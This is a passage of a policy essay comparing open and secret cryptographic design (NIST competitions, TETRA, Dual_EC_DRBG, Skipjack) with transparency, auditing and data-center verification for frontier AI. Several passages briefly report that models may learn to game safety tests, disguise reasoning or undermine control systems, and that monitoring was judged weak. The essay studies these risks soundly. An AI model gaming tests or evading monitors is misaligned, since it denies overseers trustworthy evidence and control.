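Bernstein points out that any process that discards broken designs will look perfect on the day it chooses. Its real failure rate becomes clear only after people have spent years looking for more attacks. He therefore compared all 69 submissions with those that survived the first round and those that NIST picked for the second. He found strikingly high failure rates in all three groups, and the differences between them were not what one might expect. He also warns that the true rates could be much higher, because he counted only published failures.

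His tally also leaves out software mistakes. In *Understanding lattice risks*, a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog, he notes that the reference program for Kyber, which NIST had standardized as ML-KEM, needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing attacks. Most other Kyber programs needed patches too. The published mathematics was unaffected, so a reviewer who read only the specification would have found nothing wrong.

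Small improvements in attacks can also add up. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking one size of lattice would take about 2^150 operations. Many later attacks each reduced the work a little, and together they brought it far below that estimate. Bernstein asks what would happen if attackers found such improvements before the public did. He wants people to combine a new post-quantum method with an older elliptic-curve one, so that an attacker would have to break both.

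Bernstein entered several designs in the competition and has been in a long dispute with NIST, so he is not a neutral judge. But anyone can check his list against the published attacks. He doesn't oppose competitions. In another paper, Bernstein (2024) says he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without a competition.

### The secret ciphers in police radios

TETRA is a European radio standard from 1995 that police, emergency services and operators of critical infrastructure use in more than 100 countries. The standards body ETSI kept TETRA's four original encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, secret and gave them only to approved manufacturers that signed confidentiality agreements.

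Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, bought a TETRA radio and extracted its encryption algorithms. They found that TEA1, sold mainly for commercial use and export, takes an 80-bit key but shrinks it to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer with a good graphics card can try in about a minute. An attacker could listen to encrypted conversations without the users noticing.

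Another weakness affected all four algorithms. TETRA encrypts a message by combining it with a stream of random-looking bits that depends on the key and the time. The radio gets the time from the network but does not check that the signal is genuine. An attacker could send the radio a false time and make it produce the same stream again, which can reveal an earlier message.

The team told the Dutch authorities in late 2021 but delayed publication until July 2023 to give manufacturers and users time to respond. By then TETRA was 28 years old. The researchers called TEA1's short key a deliberate back door. ETSI rejected the term and said export controls had determined the encryption's strength. Either way, the governments that set those rules had reason to know how weak the encryption was, but many people who relied on the radios did not.

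In November 2023, ETSI decided to publish the TETRA algorithms, including three newer ones, and released them the next year. Publication didn't fix existing radios, so users still had to install updates, switch to a stronger algorithm or add another layer of encryption, and some had to buy new equipment. But buyers could now have independent experts examine an algorithm before they paid for it, and researchers no longer had to break into a radio to study one. The extra layer of encryption was still secret, and in 2025 Midnight Blue reported that one version of it reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits.

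Researchers have broken secret ciphers in other systems besides TETRA. The GSM mobile phone standard used two secret ciphers. In 1999, researchers broke the weaker one, A5/2, within weeks of learning how it worked. In 2008, researchers worked out the secret cipher in MIFARE Classic, a chip used in huge numbers of transit and building-access cards, and showed how to copy the cards. The manufacturer asked a Dutch court to stop one group from publishing its paper, and the court refused.

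| System | Was the design public? | Introduced | Serious public break | In wide use by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA's TEA1 | No | 1995 | 2023 | Yes |
| GSM's A5/2 | No | About 1989 | 1999 | Yes |
| MIFARE Classic | No | 1994 | 2008 | Yes |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2005 | 2022 | No |
| SIKE | Yes | 2011, in an earlier form | 2022 | No, mostly trials |

Researchers did not find the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE much sooner than those in the secret systems. Once they knew how A5/2 worked, they broke it far faster than they broke Rainbow or SIKE. NIST's competition helped mainly by delaying widespread use, because most organizations waited for it to finish. If NIST had chosen SIKE after a year of review, millions of devices might have been using it when Castryck and Decru published their attack.

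### A public standard with a possible back door

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST standardized in 2006, based largely on the NSA's design. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages those keys protect.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backward from the result to the number is extremely hard. At each step the generator has a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of s × Q and uses s × P to make its next secret number.

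Whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P equal to d × Q. Multiplying the output, s × Q, by d would then give s × P, which is enough to compute every later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities. Someone who saw only P and Q would have no practical way to find d or to tell whether anybody knew it.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, about 14 months after NIST published the standard. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing d. The generator was also much slower than the alternatives, so there was little reason to use it. NIST kept it in the standard anyway, and RSA Security had made it the default in one of its products.

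In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2015. The NSA has never published d or admitted to having it, but many experts consider the matter settled. Schneier on Security's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) states as fact that the NSA backdoored the generator.

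Public review had exposed the danger early, but NIST didn't have to answer the critics, and most buyers never heard of them. NIST also held no competition in which a rival design could win. Other attackers may have benefited from the delay. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that in 2012 someone had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator. Whoever did so could probably read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

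### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

The NSA also supplied the starting values, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. One of these curves, P-256, helps protect much of the web. Anyone could use a seed to recalculate part of the curve's equation, and a scrambling function made it impractical to choose the equation first and then find a seed for it. But the NSA could have tried a vast number of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. It never explained how it chose the seeds.

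Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the most popular explanation for the seeds. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, remembered making them from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." He later tried to reproduce them but could not remember the exact words. Other people spent years guessing phrases.

In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee did not mention the joke and that Claude found the answer in less than half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. The P-256 seed dates from August 16, 1997.

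Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a prize for the answer, wrote his own program and got the same seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) then calculated how many choices the NSA could have had. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves each one produced, it had about a billion (2^30) choices. Under the most serious theory of how it might have planted a weakness, it would have needed 2^70, about a trillion times as many.

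The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest. Valsorda's figure of 16 curves allows generously for this. Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in good cryptography. Some of the speculation helped the reputation of a rival curve that Bernstein had designed. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over that one, although post-quantum methods will soon replace both.

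The NSA could have avoided much of this by publishing a few lines of code in 2000. It had made a similar mistake with the Data Encryption Standard by keeping the reasons for a sound design secret. Rijndael's designers explained how they had built their cipher, including the substitution table, where people might have suspected a back door.

### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards, rely on lattices with a repeating structure that keeps keys short. In his June post, Bernstein listed earlier attacks on simpler structured lattices and asked whether the kind used in these standards would resist such attacks for long. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure.

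The algorithm beats older attacks only when the repeating blocks are extremely large. For illustration, with invented constants, suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes n^(20 log₂ n), where n is the block size. When n is 256, the old attack takes about 2^77 steps and the new one 2^1,280. When n is 65,536, the old attack takes about 2^19,661 steps and the new one 2^5,120. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of 256 and increase security by adding more of them, so the real algorithm does not threaten them at present.

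Outside experts reached this view quickly. Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the day of the release. With help from AI models, the panel estimated that an attack on even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The next day Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised users to change nothing for now because a hasty switch could introduce mistakes. On December 3 NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and was still confident in its standards.

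Those were first opinions, and Ryan expected that working out the full consequences would take weeks or months. CIRG thought researchers would probably improve the attack soon. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic itself was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run. But everyone could now work on the same problem. NIST had already chosen a backup based on different mathematics, and CIRG urged it to standardize more alternatives.

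The release also contained good news. Anthropic reported no better attack that would work on ordinary computers, and three of its four papers strengthened the case for lattices without the repeating structure, which are slower but may be safer. CIRG asked AI companies to report such results more often, including which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them. Competitions tend to produce less of this information because researchers who fail to break a cipher usually have little to publish.

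Security researchers often report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, which Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's two-week delay was enough for a preliminary check because nobody had to replace anything urgently. The findings about cryptography already in use are a harder case, and AI companies were still withholding them in early December.

### Security, trust and what the agencies lost

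On security, the record favors open design. AES has protected vast amounts of data for 25 years without a practical attack on the full cipher, and the post-quantum competition removed many weak designs before people depended on them. The comparison with secret design is not entirely fair, because nobody outside the NSA knows how well its classified ciphers have performed. An agency with thousands of experts may be able to find most flaws by itself. ETSI and the manufacturers of phones and transit cards either had far less expertise or were willing to sell weak ciphers.

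Open design also took some access away from intelligence agencies. A government that knew about TEA1's short key could listen to foreign users who thought they were protected, and publication gave those users a reason to switch. No agency could quietly ask for a shorter key in AES, because the rules specified the key lengths and any change would have been public. Agencies can still look for mistakes in software or make mathematical discoveries, and open design better protects their own countries' data.

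Publication did less for trust when people suspected the publisher. In June 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices. Outsiders studied them closely and found no practical attack on the full versions, but experts from several allied countries opposed making them an international standard, partly because of Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency was also slow to explain its design choices. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected the ciphers for its main standard for such ciphers.

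NIST lost some trust too. Slashdot's *Mathematician Warns US Spies May Be Weakening Next-Gen Encryption*, a repost of a New Scientist story, reports that Bernstein accused NIST of hiding how much the NSA had influenced the post-quantum competition. NIST denied this. The designs and attacks were public, but some of NIST's discussions with the NSA were not, and Bernstein went to court to obtain the records. People could test the winning ciphers themselves but had to trust what NIST said about some of its reasons for preferring them.

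This distrust makes it harder for the NSA to warn people about real dangers. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that many cryptographers see the agency as a malicious actor, yet in December 2026 it was the most useful source of technical information about the undisclosed weaknesses.

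## Does the cryptography record apply to AI?

Open design worked in cryptography partly because someone who knows how a cipher such as AES works still can't read the encrypted messages without the key. Total research transparency would likewise publish the algorithms and hide the model weights, but secret weights protect much less than a secret key does. A published training method can also help readers do harm in ways that a published cipher usually can't.

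### Are model weights like a key?

*Keys in the Weights* (2025) treats a neural network's weights as a cryptographic key. The researchers trained several networks with the same design, settings and training data, changing only the random numbers each one started from. One half of each network turned text into an internal code, and the other half turned it back. Each network could decode its own code but did no better than chance on another's. Someone who knows the design, settings and training data still can't reproduce a particular set of weights without the random starting numbers.

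However, an attacker needs the exact key to read an encrypted message. Someone who wants a powerful AI doesn't need a particular set of weights, because another set trained with the same recipe will do much the same work. The networks in the experiment couldn't read each other's codes, but each could do its own task.

Getting around the secret also takes very different amounts of computation in cryptography and AI. AES with a 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. Even if testing a key took only one operation, 10^26 operations would cover about one key in 3.4 trillion. The same number of operations is enough to train a model that counts as frontier AI under California's law.

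Rivals already train such weights themselves. Quartz reports that in March 2026 the best American model outperformed the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, and that in 2025 China released 30 notable models and the United States released 50. Larsen and his coauthors want published research to help dozens of companies reach the frontier. It could not do so if keeping weights secret protected an AI's abilities as well as keeping a key secret protects a message. One critic of Plan A worries that people could make models they have already downloaded dangerous by applying newly published techniques, without training a model from scratch.

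A stolen key is also easy to replace, but RAND, an American research organization, describes weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing. Training new weights doesn't stop the thief from running the stolen ones. In this respect, weights are more like the secret message than the key. Weights can also sometimes leak through ordinary use, whereas with a good cipher the encrypted messages don't reveal the key. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* describes attacks that calculate a neural network's parameters from its answers.

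Once the algorithms were public, a shortage of chips would do more than secret weights to keep a well-funded rival from building frontier AI. But computation keeps getting cheaper. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, computation on graphics chips cost about 0.2 percent as much in 2024 as in 2006, so the price halved roughly every two years. Cryptographers can respond to faster computers by lengthening the key, but there is no equivalent way to make a published training method more expensive to use.

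### Is a training method a design or an attack?

Publishing a cipher's design mostly helps the people who will rely on it, because critics can find its flaws before anyone uses it. Publishing an attack may help attackers until users fix their systems. Hall and colleagues explain that security researchers publish attacks anyway because hiding an attack leaves the flaw in place for someone else to find, and because other designers can't learn from a mistake they never hear about. But researchers expect an attack paper to offer some insight or remedy, and they generally prefer coordinated disclosure to immediate publication.

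A training method resembles a cryptographic design in that outsiders can check it for mistakes, such as a step that accidentally teaches a model to disguise its reasoning, and everyone who uses the model benefits if they find one. But readers can also use the method to build their own AI. A company can't easily publish only what critics need, because critics have to understand how the method works, and the people running a covert project would need the same information.

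The NSA had a milder version of this problem, since it saw a good published cipher as a dangerous capability in foreign hands. Admiral Inman later thought that publication had done less damage than he had expected, but this is only slightly reassuring about AI. Encryption mainly lets people keep their messages private, while an AI might help them attack computer networks or design a pathogen.

### Who gains more from publication?

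In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them pointed out that in computer security, people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

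Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against adopting these ideas so readily. They suggested asking whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether defenders can use it, and whether a fix exists and can spread quickly. The answers often favor publishing a software flaw, because attackers might well have found it themselves, programmers can usually patch it within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

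Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear research is worse still, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

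Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. One reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no software patch can change. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the phone.

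Their framework leaves out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and public oversight, so a bad result under it does not by itself justify secrecy. They also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and say researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is the right test for compulsory publication, because the rule would apply to every frontier developer at once.

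Suppose a company invents a training method that needs only a third as much computing power. Publishing the method makes the most difference to people who could use it but could not have invented it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. This group might include a government with thousands of chips and good engineers but no outstanding researchers. A superpower's covert project might have found the method within a year or two anyway, so publication would mainly save it time. A lone criminal without chips would gain almost nothing. Releasing the code as well would help weaker engineers, and releasing the weights would help people who can't afford to train a model.

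Publication would also warn inspectors that a training run that used to take 29,000 H100s for 100 days now needs fewer than 10,000. But they could not quickly restore the old level of protection. The two governments would have to cut their cap on training runs by two-thirds and search for much smaller sites, then do both again after the next discovery. Publication would probably help the covert project more than it helped the inspectors, unless the project was about to find the method anyway.

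A safety finding can have the opposite effect. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report how their models do on tests of good behavior, but that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests. Suppose a company shows that this has happened with a popular test. A dishonest developer might use the finding to get an unsafe model past a regulator, but most attackers would have little use for it. Other developers badly need it, because a model that games the test gets the same score as a safe one. They could stop relying on the test immediately, although designing a better one and retraining their models would take longer.

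Publishing the whole new test would also let developers train their models on the questions. Hall and colleagues say they know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful once everyone knows exactly how it works. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related difficulty with Grover, a University of Washington model that wrote fake news. If everyone had been given a detector for its articles, forgers could have used it to discard the ones it recognized and post the rest, which were harder to catch.

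A partial answer is to publish how the test works but keep the questions secret, and to write new ones if they leak. Test questions are more like a cipher's key than model weights are, because they are fairly easy to replace and leaked ones no longer matter once replaced. Under total research transparency, the questions would have to go into the opaque database with the weights.

Some safety findings resemble attacks. If a researcher discovers a phrase that gets around a model's safeguards, the company can fix the copies it runs itself but not the ones people have downloaded. The researcher would do better to tell the company first, as with a software flaw, but immediate compulsory publication might not allow that.

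### The argument from computer security

Hall and colleagues think AI developers can learn from the security field's habit of inviting outsiders to find flaws. In one of their examples, companies and governments used to release datasets after removing people's names, even though some experts doubted that this protected anyone. Organizations took the danger more seriously only after researchers identified people in data from Netflix, AOL and other sources. This research helped lead to differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published statistics reveal about any one person.

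Hall and colleagues see AI companies repeating some of the security industry's early mistakes. Software companies used to threaten people who reported flaws, but many now pay for such reports. The terms of service for many prominent AI tools still prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Hall and colleagues also recommend that developers spell out which dangers a system does not protect against, as security engineers do. An outsider who thought of a new danger could then check whether the developer had claimed to deal with it.

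But Hall and colleagues accept that AI differs from security in important ways. A security system's design is usually separate from the private data it handles, while an AI's behavior depends on its training data, so publishing enough to analyze a model could expose people's private information. It can also be unclear whom to warn about a flaw. If a model has memorized private records, a researcher who discovers this might tell the developer, the owner of the records or the people they describe, and those groups may want different things. In a footnote, they add that fears of existential risk from spreading AI tools "do not have an analogue in security."

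That exception covers one of the main worries about compulsory publication. Their argument mostly concerns systems that affect the public, such as those used in hospitals, bail hearings and policing. It is persuasive there, but much weaker as a case for giving every government the methods for training frontier AI. They mention a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison for AI than computer security, because weaknesses in both biosecurity and AI are hard to fix. Biologists are generally more cautious than computer security researchers about what they publish.

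Open review also takes time. Hall and colleagues say that after damaging failures, security specialists learned to test new designs for longer before relying on them. The AES competition took three years, while AI companies often release new models months apart. An agreement that slowed AI development would give outside reviewers more time, which would make the comparison with cryptography a little closer.

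### Why cryptography was unusual in 1982

In 1982, Wallerstein warned that the voluntary review of cryptography papers would be hard to copy elsewhere because of three features of the field, none of which AI research has today.

| | Cryptography in 1982 | AI research today |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | A few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year | About 258,000 papers in 2024, including 34,000 on generative AI |
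| Who could judge the papers | The NSA, which made and broke codes itself | Several agencies, none of which trains frontier models |
| Papers that raised concerns | 2 of about 46 | Unknown, and hard to recognize in advance |

In 2024, AI researchers published 100 papers about every three and a half hours, based on Stanford HAI's figures. Submissions to NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AI programs are probably adding to the volume. When NeurIPS (2026) ran a detection program on 969 papers submitted to one part of its 2026 conference, the program flagged 28 percent of them as AI-written throughout.

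A government could afford to have experts review all 34,000 generative AI papers. At four hours per paper, the work would take about 70 full-time staff. Disagreements would be a bigger burden, with about 1,500 disputes a year if reviewers objected to the same share of papers as the NSA did in 1982. Few researchers now specialize in spotting possible harm. A fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers but only 641 ethics reviewers, or one for every 34 submissions.

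Reviewers could also miss the most important methods. According to Stanford HAI, companies working without outside partners wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only 6 in 2024, even as industry's share of notable new models grew. A government that cared only about frontier AI could ignore most of the 258,000 papers and concentrate on a few companies. The number of organizations would then be closer to what the NSA dealt with in 1982, but the government would need access to work that companies don't currently submit anywhere.

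It would also need people able to judge that work. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would have the Defense Department name research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors. NIST would set the qualifications after consulting the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. This might bring together a lot of expertise, but many of the people who best understand frontier training work for the companies they would have to judge. The NSA could compare a cryptography paper with its own secret work, but no agency has a comparable body of secret AI work.

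Even an expert might not recognize a paper that poses a security risk. "Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A security reviewer would have had little reason to delay publication, and nobody could have known how much the paper would contribute to later AI systems.

Compulsory publication avoids some of this, because no official has to approve each paper before it appears. But under Plan A the two governments would still have to decide which kinds of research to ban, ideally before anyone got results. That takes at least as much foresight as reviewing a finished paper.

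### Checking a design and checking a government

Open cryptography let people check designs. A cipher's specification is complete, and everyone who uses AES runs the same algorithm, so a critic in any country can test it without visiting a laboratory or asking for permission. But outsiders could not learn from it which codes a government was breaking or what it was building in secret. Governments had also not agreed to limit their codebreaking, so cryptographers never had to use published research to check compliance with such an agreement.

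The published standard for the NSA's random number generator was enough to show that a back door was possible, but the evidence that the agency had put one there came from leaked documents.

The recovery of the NSA's elliptic-curve seeds comes closest to an exception, but it came 29 years after the agency generated them and was possible only because the seeds were public. A covert AI project would not have to publish anything that outsiders could work from.

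## Can rivals check each other without publishing their research?

Rivals could check each other in two ways without publishing their research. Governments could let a small group of trusted inspectors see the research, or they could use hardware and mathematics to confirm, without learning a developer's methods, that it followed a rule.

### Auditors on a closed site

Under filtered transparency, the AI Futures Project's main alternative to publication, researchers and their computers would be on a guarded site with American and Chinese auditors. Any information could enter, but only three things could leave: finished model weights bound for the data centers that serve customers, reports that both sides had approved, and the people who work there. The amount of redaction in the reports could vary, and with very little, the public would see nearly as much as under total research transparency.

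Most secrets would leave in people's heads, which guards cannot search. Suppose 500 researchers work on the site and each has a 1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government what they know. The chance that at least one does so within a year is over 99 percent. If better screening cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one leak would still be 39 percent. This risk is the main reason the AI Futures Project expects nearly half of algorithmic progress to leak even under filtered transparency.

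A Chinese auditor would have to understand an American training run to judge whether it breaks the rules, and could then describe its methods to Beijing. Filtered transparency would therefore hide research from other countries much better than from the rival government.

The sealed version, which the AI Futures Project calls algorithmic security, would stop researchers and auditors from leaving or sending messages out. This is hard to do. At wartime Los Alamos, the army censored mail and restricted travel, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still met a Soviet courier in Santa Fe and gave him a description of the plutonium bomb. A stricter site would have to confine people for years, because their knowledge would stay valuable that long if an agreement slowed research.

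The auditors would still need some way to report a violation. If they could send one yes-or-no signal a day, they would need about 1,100 years to leak the 50-kilobyte algorithm description from the earlier example. But a government that received a "no" would not know what had gone wrong, and would have to decide whether to abandon a treaty on the word of people it couldn't question. The AI Futures Project calls this "handing off trust" to the auditors.

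### The Clipper chip and the Skipjack panel

In 1993 the US government tried using trusted experts to check a secret cipher it wanted people to adopt. That April it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen. Each chip had its own key, and two agencies would each hold one part of it. The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher that buyers could not check for weaknesses, so the president promised that outside experts would examine it and report publicly.

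NIST invited 11 experts, who had to get security clearances and agree not to reveal how the Skipjack cipher worked when discussing their findings. Six declined, and the other five held two three-day meetings that summer and did their own work in between. They used an NSA supercomputer to run statistical tests, checked whether Skipjack was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, and compared it with ciphers the NSA used for classified information.

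In their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* of July 28, 1993, Brickell, Denning and colleagues reported no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut for breaking the cipher. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), so if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993.

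They also concluded that Skipjack would stay secure if its design became public. The government had other reasons to keep the design secret. Anyone who knew it could build compatible devices that shut the police out, and could learn techniques that the NSA used in its classified ciphers.

Brickell and colleagues admitted they didn't have time for a full evaluation, which would have taken many person-years. Dozens of people at the NSA had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year, so the panel mainly reviewed their work. The public therefore had to trust the NSA's evaluation and five people's opinion of it.

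An anonymous critic on the Interesting People mailing list asked whether any of the five were codebreakers. The question was unfair to Ernest Brickell, who had won a $1,000 prize in 1984 for breaking one of Ralph Merkle's encryption systems. But some of the others had ties that made them look less independent. Walter Tuchman had led the IBM team that worked with the NSA on DES, and David Maher was working on an AT&T phone device that used the Clipper chip. Many critics also objected to the government holding people's keys, and no finding about the cipher could change their minds.

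In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a serious flaw in another part of the system. Before two devices communicated, the sender's chip produced a 128-bit block that would let the police recover the key for that conversation. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a 16-bit check. Sixteen bits have only 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks on their own chip until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The devices would then encrypt normally, but the block would be useless to the police. The delay made this impractical for most phone calls, but not for email.

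Blaze did this without knowing how Skipjack worked, so keeping the cipher secret was not enough to protect police access. The panel had planned to cover the rest of the system in a final report, which it does not seem to have published.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, and within a year Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. So the panel's judgment has held up, but the public didn't learn how small the safety margin was until outsiders could study the design. A rival government would probably be harder to persuade than the American public was, especially if it had no say in choosing the experts.

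### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI companies have recently started letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving staff from the nonprofit METR "employee-like access." Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions.

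Anthropic gives six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

A METR review from October 20 shows why seeing private evidence matters, although METR wrote it under older and stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. But they thought this was mainly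 because the models were not capable enough, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review reported this without publishing the examples, but its readers had to trust METR's account of them.

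The public had to take even more of METR's next assessment on trust. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were close to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

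Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

The private evidence mattered here too. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning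 threshold.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Dean and Larsen's proposal for slowing AI development would depend on this kind of information. A company can withdraw from a voluntary check, but a treaty would have to make such checks mandatory.

Before METR's team began working inside Anthropic, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the arrangement would not work because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR shares a research center with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors have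 legal powers.

METR has disclosed some of these problems itself. It reported that a member of the assessment team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in the future for criticizing redactions. Even so, it criticized Anthropic's redactions and risk report.

### A narrower arrangement at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access for outside evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask for delays.

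Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the systems meant to control them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what had limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

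NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

A dispute over access broke out within three weeks. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

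Apollo at least had the right to complain in public. A treaty would need to define inspectors' access in advance and penalize any company or government that refused it. It would also need many more inspectors, since all these teams are small and each studies a single company.

### Six ways to watch a data center

Technical verification would replace some of the inspectors' judgment with measurements. Governments could eventually use six largely independent approaches to verification for data centers with thousands of advanced AI chips, three based on hardware and three on people.

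| Approach | How it could work | How a cheat might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip keeps a signed record of the programs it runs | Tamper with the chip, which is in the cheat's own building |
| Monitors on network cables | Devices record the traffic between chips, which is very heavy during training | Disguise the traffic or bypass the monitor |
| Physical sensors | Instruments measure power use and other signs of activity | Run dummy work to confuse the readings |
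| Whistleblower programs | Employees can report violations safely | Threaten employees or tell few of them |
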